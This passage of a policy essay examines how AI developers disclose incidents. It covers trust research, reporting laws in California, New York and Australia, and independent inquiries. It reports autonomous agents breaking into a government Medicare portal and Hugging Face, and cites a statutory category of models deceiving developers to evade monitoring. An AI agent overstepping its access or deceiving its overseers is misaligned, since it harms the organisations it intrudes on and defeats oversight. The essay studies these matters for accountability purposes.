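Later tests have mostly supported the basic result while adding conditions. Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper had already found, in *Stormy Weather* (2003), that coming forward made an organisation's spokespeople more credible to journalists but also made the journalists more interested in the story. An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe (2012) found that an organisation that broke its own news needed only to give plain information, while one that others had exposed also needed to apologise or make amends. In Australia, the Prime Minister rather than OpenAI broke the news, and the company apologised repeatedly. Nobody can say how much the apologies helped, because no pollster asked the same Australians about the company before and after.

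*Softening the Blow* (2014), by Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe, reported three experiments in which a company seemed more trustworthy when it disclosed bad news about itself than when a third party did. The advantage was greatest for companies that already had a poor reputation, perhaps because people didn't expect them to be honest. This is encouraging for AI developers, whose reputation is mostly poor. OpenAI was already one of Australia's 20 least trusted companies, according to a Roy Morgan survey reported by Information Age. But participants in an experiment read only one story about a company, while Australians read about OpenAI's agents for weeks as the number of websites grew. A company that has to disclose bad news repeatedly may gain less trust each time.

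All these experiments compare self-disclosure with exposure, but a company can also stay silent and hope nobody finds out. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, includes this option, although it covers people and organisations that had used AI in their work rather than AI incidents. Across 13 experiments, those who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than those who kept quiet and were not found out. In the last experiment, exposure by someone else damaged trust more than disclosure did.

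If AI incidents follow the same order, whether silence pays depends on the chance of being found out. Let *S* stand for the trust a company keeps if it stays silent and nobody finds out, *D* for its trust if it discloses, and *E* for its trust if others expose it. With a probability *p* of exposure, a silent company can expect (1 − *p*)*S* + *pE*. Silence beats disclosure when this exceeds *D*, that is, when

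*p* < (*S* − *D*) / (*S* − *E*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 50 on a scale of 100, *D* is 40 and *E* is 20. Silence then has the better expected result whenever the chance of exposure is below 10/30, or one in three. The chance of exposure for the Medicare breach may well have been lower than that, given Kwon's admission that it might have gone undiscovered. OpenAI had stayed silent before, about a different kind of incident. A hacker broke into the company in 2023, and executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the police, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*. *The New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024.

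Honesty is therefore the best policy for a company's reputation only when someone else is likely to find out about the incident. Outside evaluators, alert victims, journalists and protected whistleblowers all raise the probability of discovery, *p*, and so make disclosure more attractive even to a company that cares only about its image.

There are fewer studies of AI failures themselves, and they address different questions. *When Algorithms Fail* (Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers reacted less harshly to a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm, because they saw the algorithm as having less of a mind and therefore less responsibility. The difference shrank when the algorithm seemed more human. Developers therefore have reason to choose their words carefully, and readers have reason to notice them. Albanese said, roughly, that the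 agent in the Medicare breach "didn't accept no for an answer", which makes it sound like a wilful person. Based on the experiments, this might lead people to blame the company more, but they might instead blame the agent and excuse the company. Researchers do not seem to have tested this with a break-in by an agent, or to have varied who announces one. An experiment could do both quite cheaply by attributing the same account of a break-in to a company, a minister or a newspaper.

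### Candour that lowers acceptance and raises trust

In a 2021 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested how governments should talk about the drawbacks of COVID-19 vaccines. Among more than 13,000 American and Danish participants, some read a vague, reassuring message about a vaccine, and others read a specific message that openly described either good features or bad ones.

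Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. The vague message did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

A developer that reports an incident candidly should perhaps expect a similar split. Some customers will stop using the agent, and may be right to, but they may also be more likely to believe the company when it says a year later that it has fixed the problem. A firm that judges its disclosure by the next month's sales will wrongly conclude that candour failed, as will a government that judges its own by how calm the public is.

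One weakness of the comparison is that health authorities had not caused the vaccine's side effects and gained nothing personally from people taking it, so they were being candid about somebody else's product. A developer that admits to a break-in is admitting its own failure, which may lower trust more than its candour raises it. The closest parallel in the Medicare case is therefore the government, which told Australians about OpenAI's agent. Even that parallel is imperfect, because the government also had to admit that its own systems had detected nothing. Another weakness is that Petersen and colleagues measured trust immediately after people had read a message.

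### Whether self-disclosure is only publicity

A cynic will say that a company that discloses its own bad news is managing its reputation, and the experiments on stealing thunder were partly meant to teach companies how to do so. Some of what happened around the hearing in Sydney supports this view. OpenAI released Kwon's apology before he gave it. He made a short statement to journalists and took no questions, and Altman declined to appear. OpenAI and Anthropic were both waiting for clearance of large Australian data centres in which they had agreed to be the main customers. Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice was good, but it was awkward coming from OpenAI, whose agent had just broken into one.

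There is some evidence that calling a disclosure tactical can cancel its benefit. Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams (2003) repeated the courtroom experiment, but had the opposing lawyer tell the mock jurors that the other side had revealed its own bad news as a tactic. Revealing the bad news first, known as "stealing thunder", then no longer helped that side.

A disclosure made for self-serving reasons can still be true and useful. Services Australia could close the weakness in its portal whatever OpenAI's reasons for writing. A disclosure should be judged by whether it contains anything the company would have preferred to leave out, and whether somebody else can check it. Kwon's description of the breach as "not super-sophisticated" does poorly on both criteria, because it is an opinion that makes the model look less dangerous and the government's website look worse. His statement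 that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites does better, because any agency that later discovers one in its own records can show that the company's search missed it. The email of 10 September did better still, because in it OpenAI offered evidence to people who could test the claim on their own server.

Dismissing every disclosure as publicity would also discourage companies that are still deciding whether to disclose. If the public gives a company no more credit for confessing than for being caught, *D* falls to the level of *E*, the fraction on the right of the inequality becomes 1, and staying silent is the better choice whenever there is any chance of escaping notice. A sensible sceptic gives a company some credit for coming forward while remaining suspicious of what it says.

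## Reporting laws and what they keep from the public

A company that cares only about its image will stay silent whenever it expects nobody to find out, so legislators have begun to require reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Articles 55 and 73 of the European Union's AI Act cover serious incidents, and Australia announced a reporting duty after the breach of its Medicare portal. Under both American laws, developers report incidents to a state office rather than to the public.

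### Telling a regulator and telling the public

A regulator who receives an incident report can question the company and warn other developers. The company may then take more care and become more trustworthy, even if the public never hears about the incident. But citizens gain no evidence from a report they cannot read, so they have to trust the regulator as well as the company. Since most Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI well, they may not find the regulator much easier to trust.

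A public account gives more people a chance to find mistakes than a report that only a regulator sees. If the fictional Corvane had published one in March, Eastmoor's patients could have connected their cancelled appointments with the agent, and a journalist could have asked the hospital about patient files. The engineers who had seen the record of the 1,900 opened files would have known at once that the company was misleading people.

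California's legislators state in the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that mandatory reporting is needed to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. The act requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and respond to incidents, and a report on each new model. If they black out part of a document, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full version for five years.

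These documents cover plans and test results. Reports of actual incidents are exempt from California's public records law, so a citizen can read how a company plans to handle an incident but not what it told the state after one happened.

### What California and New York require

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

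- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
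- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York's list is the same as California's, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that the two states define catastrophic risk identically. The main difference is the reporting deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72 hours a marked departure from California's 15 days. The table also includes Australia's proposal as it stood in December 2026.

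| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Australia (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia, not yet defined |
| What they must report | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Incidents, including "misaligned" behaviour, not yet defined |
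| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Rapidly" |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | Not announced |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Australian government |
| Official reporting afterwards | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Yearly report on AI safety, from 2028 | Not announced |
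| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | "Significant", amount not announced |

The New York penalties come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which reported them when the governor first signed the law, before the final amendments of March 2026. CalMatters (2025) gives California's maximum penalty for violating a framework.

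Corvane told its regulator five days after its engineer found the problem, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. OpenAI said nothing about the Medicare breach for 29 days, which would have missed both. But neither incident was serious enough for the deadlines to apply. California's deadline also has the same weakness as Anthropic's promise to Australia, because it runs only from discovery and the reporting rules do not set how often a developer must look for incidents.

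The report can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither asks who was affected, whether those people know, or how long the incident went unnoticed. Under California's reporting section, also available on Counsel Stack, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Corvane's false assurance about patient files would probably fall outside that clause because it did not concern a catastrophe.

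Members of the public can also report incidents, which may help when a victim notices one before the developer does. California's office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. Both kinds of report appear to be exempt from the state's public records law.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's heaviest duties, including the published framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. OpenAI was spending about $1 million every two days searching its records for incidents. Large developers may worry more about the embarrassment of breaking the law, but that deters them only if the public is likely to hear about it.

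### An agent in a foreign government's files

Suppose a developer in California runs an internal test in which an AI agent collects figures on road spending. The agent enters a foreign transport ministry's website without permission and reads non-public files. Nobody is hurt, and the ministry doesn't notice.

SB 53 would not require a report because of the lack of harm. The act counts a cyberattack by an unsupervised model as a possible source of catastrophe only if the attack could cause harm on the act's catastrophic scale, and reading a ministry's files falls far short of that. The fact that the test was internal would not by itself rule out a report, since developers have to say whether a reportable incident involved internal use.

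The answer could change if the agent had also hidden its activity from the developer's monitors. The act covers only deception of the developer, so deceiving the ministry's website would not be enough. The behaviour would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it did. If the developer concluded that the risk was no greater, it would file nothing, and the state would have no report to question.

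New York's law would give the same result because it uses the same definitions. Its shorter deadline applies only once an incident qualifies. In the European Union, reporting would depend on whether reading the files counts as a "serious incident" under the AI Act and the European Commission's guidance on it.

Under either American law, the public would not learn of the case, and the ministry might not either. Even when an incident is reportable, California's clause on sharing reports lets officials send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or the organisation that the agent entered.

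The state might still hear about the agent in two indirect ways. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that took the intrusion seriously might mention it there, although those summaries are confidential too. A company could also promise in its published framework to notify anyone whose systems its agents enter. The act requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the state might be able to enforce such a promise, but a court could find that the promise was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

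The invented case closely resembles the Medicare breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report that relies on Reuters.

A high threshold has advantages. A small state office that received a report on every stray agent could easily overlook the dangerous ones. California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. But they passed the act in September 2025, before developers had found this kind of incident in their records. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

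### Australia's proposal

Australia would probably set the threshold much lower. On 10 November 2026, the government announced that frontier AI companies would have to notify it rapidly of incidents. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press story, gives "misaligned behavior" as an example, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. On that wording, an agent that read a ministry's files would count as an incident even if it hurt nobody. It is less clear whether a company would have to report a break-in at another country's ministry to Australia.

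By December, this was still a proposal without a draft bill, and ČT24 reports that the government wants to introduce one in 2027. In *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Piper Alderman lists the open questions, including which companies the law would cover, what counts as an incident, what "rapidly" means and how large the penalties would be. The government has, however, accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. In its final report, a parliamentary committee also called for clear deadlines.

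Companies would have to publish their safety frameworks, much as in California. But the duties Piper Alderman lists do not include telling the public about an incident, so Australians would still depend on the government to disclose it.

The government has already shown how that can go wrong. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it published the review's recommendations but not the full report, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was because of national security. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", and that Australians should feel "an enormous sense of confidence" about this, even though they could not read the report themselves. There may be good reasons to withhold it. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Department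 of Home Affairs has ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that agents could exploit, and a public list of those weaknesses would help intruders.

The committee also recommended protecting companies that report. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that if a company was required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to penalise it. They could still penalise it for what they found through their own investigations. The November announcement did not mention such "limited-use" protections, but the official review had recommended exploring something similar.

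### The argument from aviation

People who defend confidential reporting often point to aviation, where NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protects those who report to it. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway may be the only person who knows how it happened. If telling anyone could end her career, she may keep quiet, and another pilot may make the same mistake. A developer that finds a stray AI agent in its records is in a similar position, because the victim may never notice and only the developer may know.

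The earlier calculation of when silence pays shows why confidentiality could help. With 50 points of trust for undetected silence, 40 for disclosure and 20 for exposure, silence paid whenever the chance of exposure was below one in three. Suppose that a confidential report to a regulator costs the company only 2 points, which leaves it with 48. Silence now pays only if the chance of exposure is below

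(50 − 48) / (50 − 20) = 1/15, or about 7%.

The company has much more reason to report, but it keeps the extra 8 points because the public doesn't know what happened. A penalty for concealment could also encourage reporting, without secrecy. If the penalty hurt the company as much as losing another 30 points, exposure would leave it with −10 points, and it would do better by staying silent than by disclosing publicly only if the chance of exposure was below one in six (10/60).

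Critics of the comparison reply that aviation also has public accident reports. Passengers can read why an aircraft crashed, even though they may never see what a pilot reported in confidence. California does almost the opposite. It requires reports mainly of the most serious incidents and keeps them confidential. The only near misses it requires reports about are cases where a model deceives its developer, although confidentiality would probably do the most good for near-miss reports.

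AI developers are also easier to identify than pilots, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train the largest models. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. If the report describes one model that deceived its developer, readers may work out which company was responsible. If the office removes enough detail to prevent that, readers may suspect every developer, including those that had no incident. California's exemption is in a public statute, which meets part of Gutmann and Thompson's test for secrecy, but no one can use a yearly total to review a particular case afterwards.

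A law can protect those who report incidents from punishment, publicity or both. California's reporting section keeps the reports confidential but offers no immunity. The Australian committee's idea is closer to the reverse, because limiting how regulators use a report need not stop anyone from publishing it. A law could therefore bar penalties based on a company's own prompt report and still provide for the report's publication once the victim had repaired its systems. Companies would still fear bad publicity, but that fear deserves less sympathy in a company with $500 million in revenue than in a pilot who might lose her job.

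Neither side has much evidence from AI. Nobody appears to have compared how many incidents developers report with and without confidentiality. Australia's limited-use protections are meant to encourage early reporting, which doesn't show that they do. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach though it had no legal duty to. Kwon did not mention fear of penalties when he explained the delay, but he would have had little reason to admit it to a parliamentary committee.

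The best evidence for making incidents public is that Anthropic began searching its own records after the attack on Hugging Face became known. A confidential report to a regulator would have prompted that search only if the regulator had warned other developers, which it could have done privately. This is one episode, and Anthropic might have searched anyway.

California's first yearly report will add some information, but a low number of reported incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that few incidents occurred, that few fit the definition, or that companies did not report them.

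## Independent investigation

Even under a strict reporting law, the developer decides what it found and how to describe it. An independent investigation can check that description. Here, "independent" means that the party under investigation does not control the investigators and cannot stop them from publishing. Companies use the word more loosely, sometimes for any review that included outsiders, so it helps to ask who appointed the investigators, who paid them, who gave them access, who decided what they could publish, and who could compel evidence.

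### Five tests of independence

Whoever appoints the investigators usually also sets their questions. If Corvane, the invented developer, hired an evaluator to find out how quickly its engineers had stopped the agent, the evaluator could answer truthfully without ever coming across the 1,900 patient files. Investigators also have a reason to be lenient if they hope for more work from whoever is paying them. An evaluator who sees only the records Corvane picked may not notice what is missing, and if Corvane can edit the report, its readers may not notice either. If Corvane refuses to hand over a record, only someone with legal powers can force it to.

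An inquiry can fail some of these tests and still be useful. A company that wants to know the truth will open its records without a subpoena, and its own engineers may find the cause first. But outsiders cannot tell in advance which companies want the truth, and the power to compel evidence matters most when a company does not.

The tests also leave out competence, but even an independent inquiry is of little use if the investigators cannot interpret the evidence. Competence is also scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has struggled to hire enough researchers.

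### The Hugging Face reports

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own, and said so publicly a day later. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page one.

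OpenAI's report was internal. Fortune (2026) quoted the company in July as saying that its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review, with help from external advisers. In the report, OpenAI nevertheless admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. In a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company added that one of its teams had seen some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant it was.

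Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI invited them and set the dates they could examine. They agreed on seven questions with the company. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. The team could therefore study the agents' behavior but not the company's conduct, which is what the public most needs to know about when deciding whether to trust the company. The team also did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

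METR and Redwood took no fee for the inquiry, which counts in favour of its independence. They did use about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. That is a large sum, but they could hardly have kept the access as income.

The three investigators had good access by industry standards. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model behind about 95% of the agents, a model that OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. Before this inquiry, METR had listed what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, the list included running every model involved, reproducing the behaviour in similar situations, and searching the training data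 for earlier cases. The investigators got the transcripts and interviews on the list, but none of these three things.

An episode during the inquiry shows why access matters. For the first two of their three visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the set was, they took a random sample of 100 of the agents' messages to each other. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI then searched more carefully and raised the number to six. When the team pointed out the gap in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. The team estimated that the agents in this larger set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

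OpenAI's first search was too narrow, and there is no sign that the company had hidden anything. But a team that had not run this check would have unknowingly based its report on a fraction of the evidence. The team also depended on OpenAI's goodwill to fix the problem, because it could not have forced the company to hand over the rest.

Another weakness was that AI agents read most of the material, because three people could not read it all in six days. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents that took part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies, but could not rule out that it had misled them.

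OpenAI could also remove any information from the text that was not already public, except the team's description of the scope and terms of its work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected how they drafted and edited. They stand by their conclusions, and it is to their credit that they disclosed the pressure. They called OpenAI's cooperation an "excellent precedent". It may be one, but a group that hopes to be invited again has a reason to be polite, so readers learn more from what the group could not check than from its praise.

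By the definition used here, the inquiry was only partly independent. OpenAI described it in grander terms over time. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) called it a "third-party assessment" that would inform the company's report, and in the 26 August post it called it "an independent investigation".

The reports did not satisfy everyone. In July, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had already asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report omitted its instructions to the agents and had less technical detail than Hugging Face's. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialists at the research firm IANS said OpenAI's report left open what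 standards and governance the industry should adopt. Commentators on AI safety forums mostly welcomed the outside report, but several complained that the team was too small and its remit too narrow, and at least one refused to call it independent. No pollster appears to have asked whether any of the reports changed people's trust in OpenAI.

### Two inquiries with legal powers

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and Australia's royal commissions can investigate without being invited. The table compares the Hugging Face inquiry with the NTSB investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, and the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme.

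| | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | NTSB on Tempe | Royal Commission on Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the investigators? | OpenAI | The president and Senate, who fill the seats on a standing board | A government elected after the scheme had ended |
| Who paid? | The two groups, with free use of OpenAI's models | Congress | The government |
| Who gave access? | OpenAI | The law | The law |
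| Who controlled publication? | The two groups, subject to OpenAI's redactions | The board | The government, which published all but one chapter |
| Who could compel evidence? | Nobody | The board | The commission |

On 18 March 2018 a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. A safety operator was behind the wheel. The next day the city's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Uber would probably not be at fault.

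Twenty months later, the NTSB found that the immediate cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", including poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, and criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Police investigating who broke the traffic laws might never have discovered this.

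Uber took part in the investigation. Under the NTSB's rules, a company can supply engineers and information, but the board decides when to release the findings. That same spring, the board removed Tesla from another crash inquiry because the company had published its own account too early, though Tesla said it had left by choice. In the OpenAI investigation, by contrast, the company decided which non-public facts the investigators could release.

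The NTSB cannot punish anyone. Prosecutors decided they had no criminal case against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The board asked the federal road safety regulator to make developers submit safety assessments, but submitting them remained voluntary. The law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less to fear from cooperating, even though the board publishes its findings.

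The Tempe crash probably lowered trust in self-driving cars. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash. The figure was 71% in January 2019, ten months before the NTSB finished its investigation. The association then changed its questions, so its surveys cannot show whether the findings reassured anyone or whether people noticed them.

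In Robodebt, the government both operated the system and hid its fault. From 2015 until 2019, a government department compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with their annual income from tax records. It spread the annual income evenly over the year and demanded money from people whose declarations did not match. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have cheated. Most people would not now call this simple arithmetic AI, but the recipients were in the same position as someone facing an AI system they cannot inspect. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

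Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averages did not fit the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 but did not settle whether it was legal, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. The royal commission later found that departments had misled the Ombudsman's office. Although the Ombudsman had no stake in the scheme, the report made it look better than it was because the office relied too much on what the departments told it.

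A federal judge faced a similar lack of evidence when he approved a settlement with the victims in 2021. He recalled the saying that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, had far more evidence when she led the royal commission. She questioned ministers and officials in public and obtained their internal emails and legal advice. In her report of July 2023, she called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, who had been the responsible minister and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

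The consequences came slowly. In a sealed chapter of its report, the commission referred some individuals for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, after their lawyers reopened the case with evidence the commission had uncovered. The government accepted Holmes's 56 recommendations in full or in principle, but rejected her closing proposal to end the special secrecy of cabinet documents, which had helped keep the scheme's origins from the public.

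The commission is weakest on appointment. Labor set it up three months after defeating the government whose ministers were under investigation, and Morrison later complained of a "political lynching". His complaint doesn't refute findings that rest on his own government's documents, but citizens can't count on an inquiry that begins only after a change of government. If Morrison's government had been re-elected in 2022, there might have been no royal commission.

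In OECD surveys, the share of Australians with high or moderately high trust in the federal government rose from 38% in 2021 to 46% in late 2023, after Holmes had reported. The inquiry may not have caused the rise, since the government had also changed and the worst of the pandemic had passed. But the figures count against the fear that exposing official wrongdoing must reduce trust in the state as a whole.

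### An investigator who belongs to the company

Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987) begins with an incident that a company handles by itself. In the boardroom of Omni Consumer Products, the executive Dick Jones demonstrates ED-209, an armed police robot. It orders a junior executive named Kinney to put down his gun. He obeys, but the robot shoots him dead. Jones calls this a "glitch". The head of the company complains that the delay could cost $50 million in interest, and a rival executive uses the failure to promote his own project. No one on screen suggests finding out why the robot fired or telling anybody outside the room.

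Later in the film, Jones tells this rival in private that he had a guaranteed military sale and did not care whether ED-209 worked. RoboCop, a murdered policeman whom the company has rebuilt as a cyborg, eventually exposes Jones. He is a capable investigator with a perfect recording of whatever he sees and hears, but a hidden instruction prevents him from acting against senior executives. Even after he plays the board a recording of Jones confessing to a murder, he cannot act until the head of the company fires Jones.

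The film is a satire, and its boardroom is not typical. OpenAI published a long account of its own failures, despite the limits it set. But the hidden instruction illustrates what can go wrong with internal inquiries. RoboCop has excellent evidence but can act on it only because the head of the company is innocent. If he had been part of the crime, nobody outside the boardroom would have heard the recording.

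In "Hated in the Nation" (2016), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, police detective Karin Parke testifies at a public hearing about robot bees that a company built to replace real bees that had died. The government had paid for them because it also wanted to use them to watch the population secretly. A hacker used the bees' hidden facial recognition to target people whom social media users had named, and then the users themselves, killing 387,036 people.

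The hearing reveals the state secret, but far too late to help anyone. During the emergency, the detectives lose time because the official who knows about the surveillance does not tell them until they have nearly worked it out. Investigators with the power to inspect the project before the attacks might have asked who else could use the surveillance feature. The episode never reveals who appointed the hearing or what it concludes, so viewers cannot judge its independence. It does show that even a public inquiry can miss important evidence. After Parke testifies, she receives a message, which the people running the hearing do not know about, suggesting that a colleague presumed dead has tracked down the hacker abroad.

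### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers now offer to give outside evaluators access before an incident occurs. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

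This arrangement is clearly better on access and publication than the six days at OpenAI. An evaluator who already works in the building may notice an incident that the company has not yet found, or has found but not disclosed. That might have shortened the 29 days during which OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach without disclosing it. The arrangement also does fairly well on payment. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators may not own shares in the company or take its funding.

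But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, and they cannot force it to provide evidence. METR is so far the only group with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot refuse its inspectors, who answer to an authority that can give the bank orders.

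METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows why the terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let the company veto the entire review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto may have done no harm in that case, but readers had to take the two parties' word for that.

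METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, worsening the risks. He also said that this work was separate from the new scheme of embedded evaluators.

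McCandlish's reason may be sound. It is the argument from imitation again, which applies better to technical details than to most other facts. But readers of such a report cannot check the evidence and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, though that may be an improvement. The new terms would be a real advance if the narrow categories of redaction left enough in an incident report for others to test it. So far nobody has seen METR publish one under those terms.

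### The accord, the audit laws and the FTC

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. President Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police", the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. An auditor could ask for the records of an incident, but if the company refused, the auditor could only resign or complain. Either could embarrass the company if the auditor were free to explain why.

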